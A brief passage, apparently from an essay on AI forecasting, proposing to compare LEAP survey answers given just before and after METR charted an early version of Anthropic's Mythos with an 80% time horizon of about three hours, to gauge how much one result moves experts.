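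Sometimes a result is published while a survey is still open, which allows a rougher version of the same test. On 8 May 2026, three days before LEAP's spring survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to its chart. The model's 80% time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the previous best and already close to what the panel's experts expected for the end of the year. Comparing answers from just before and just after that date would show roughly how much one published result moves experts, provided that last-minute respondents aren't too different from the others.
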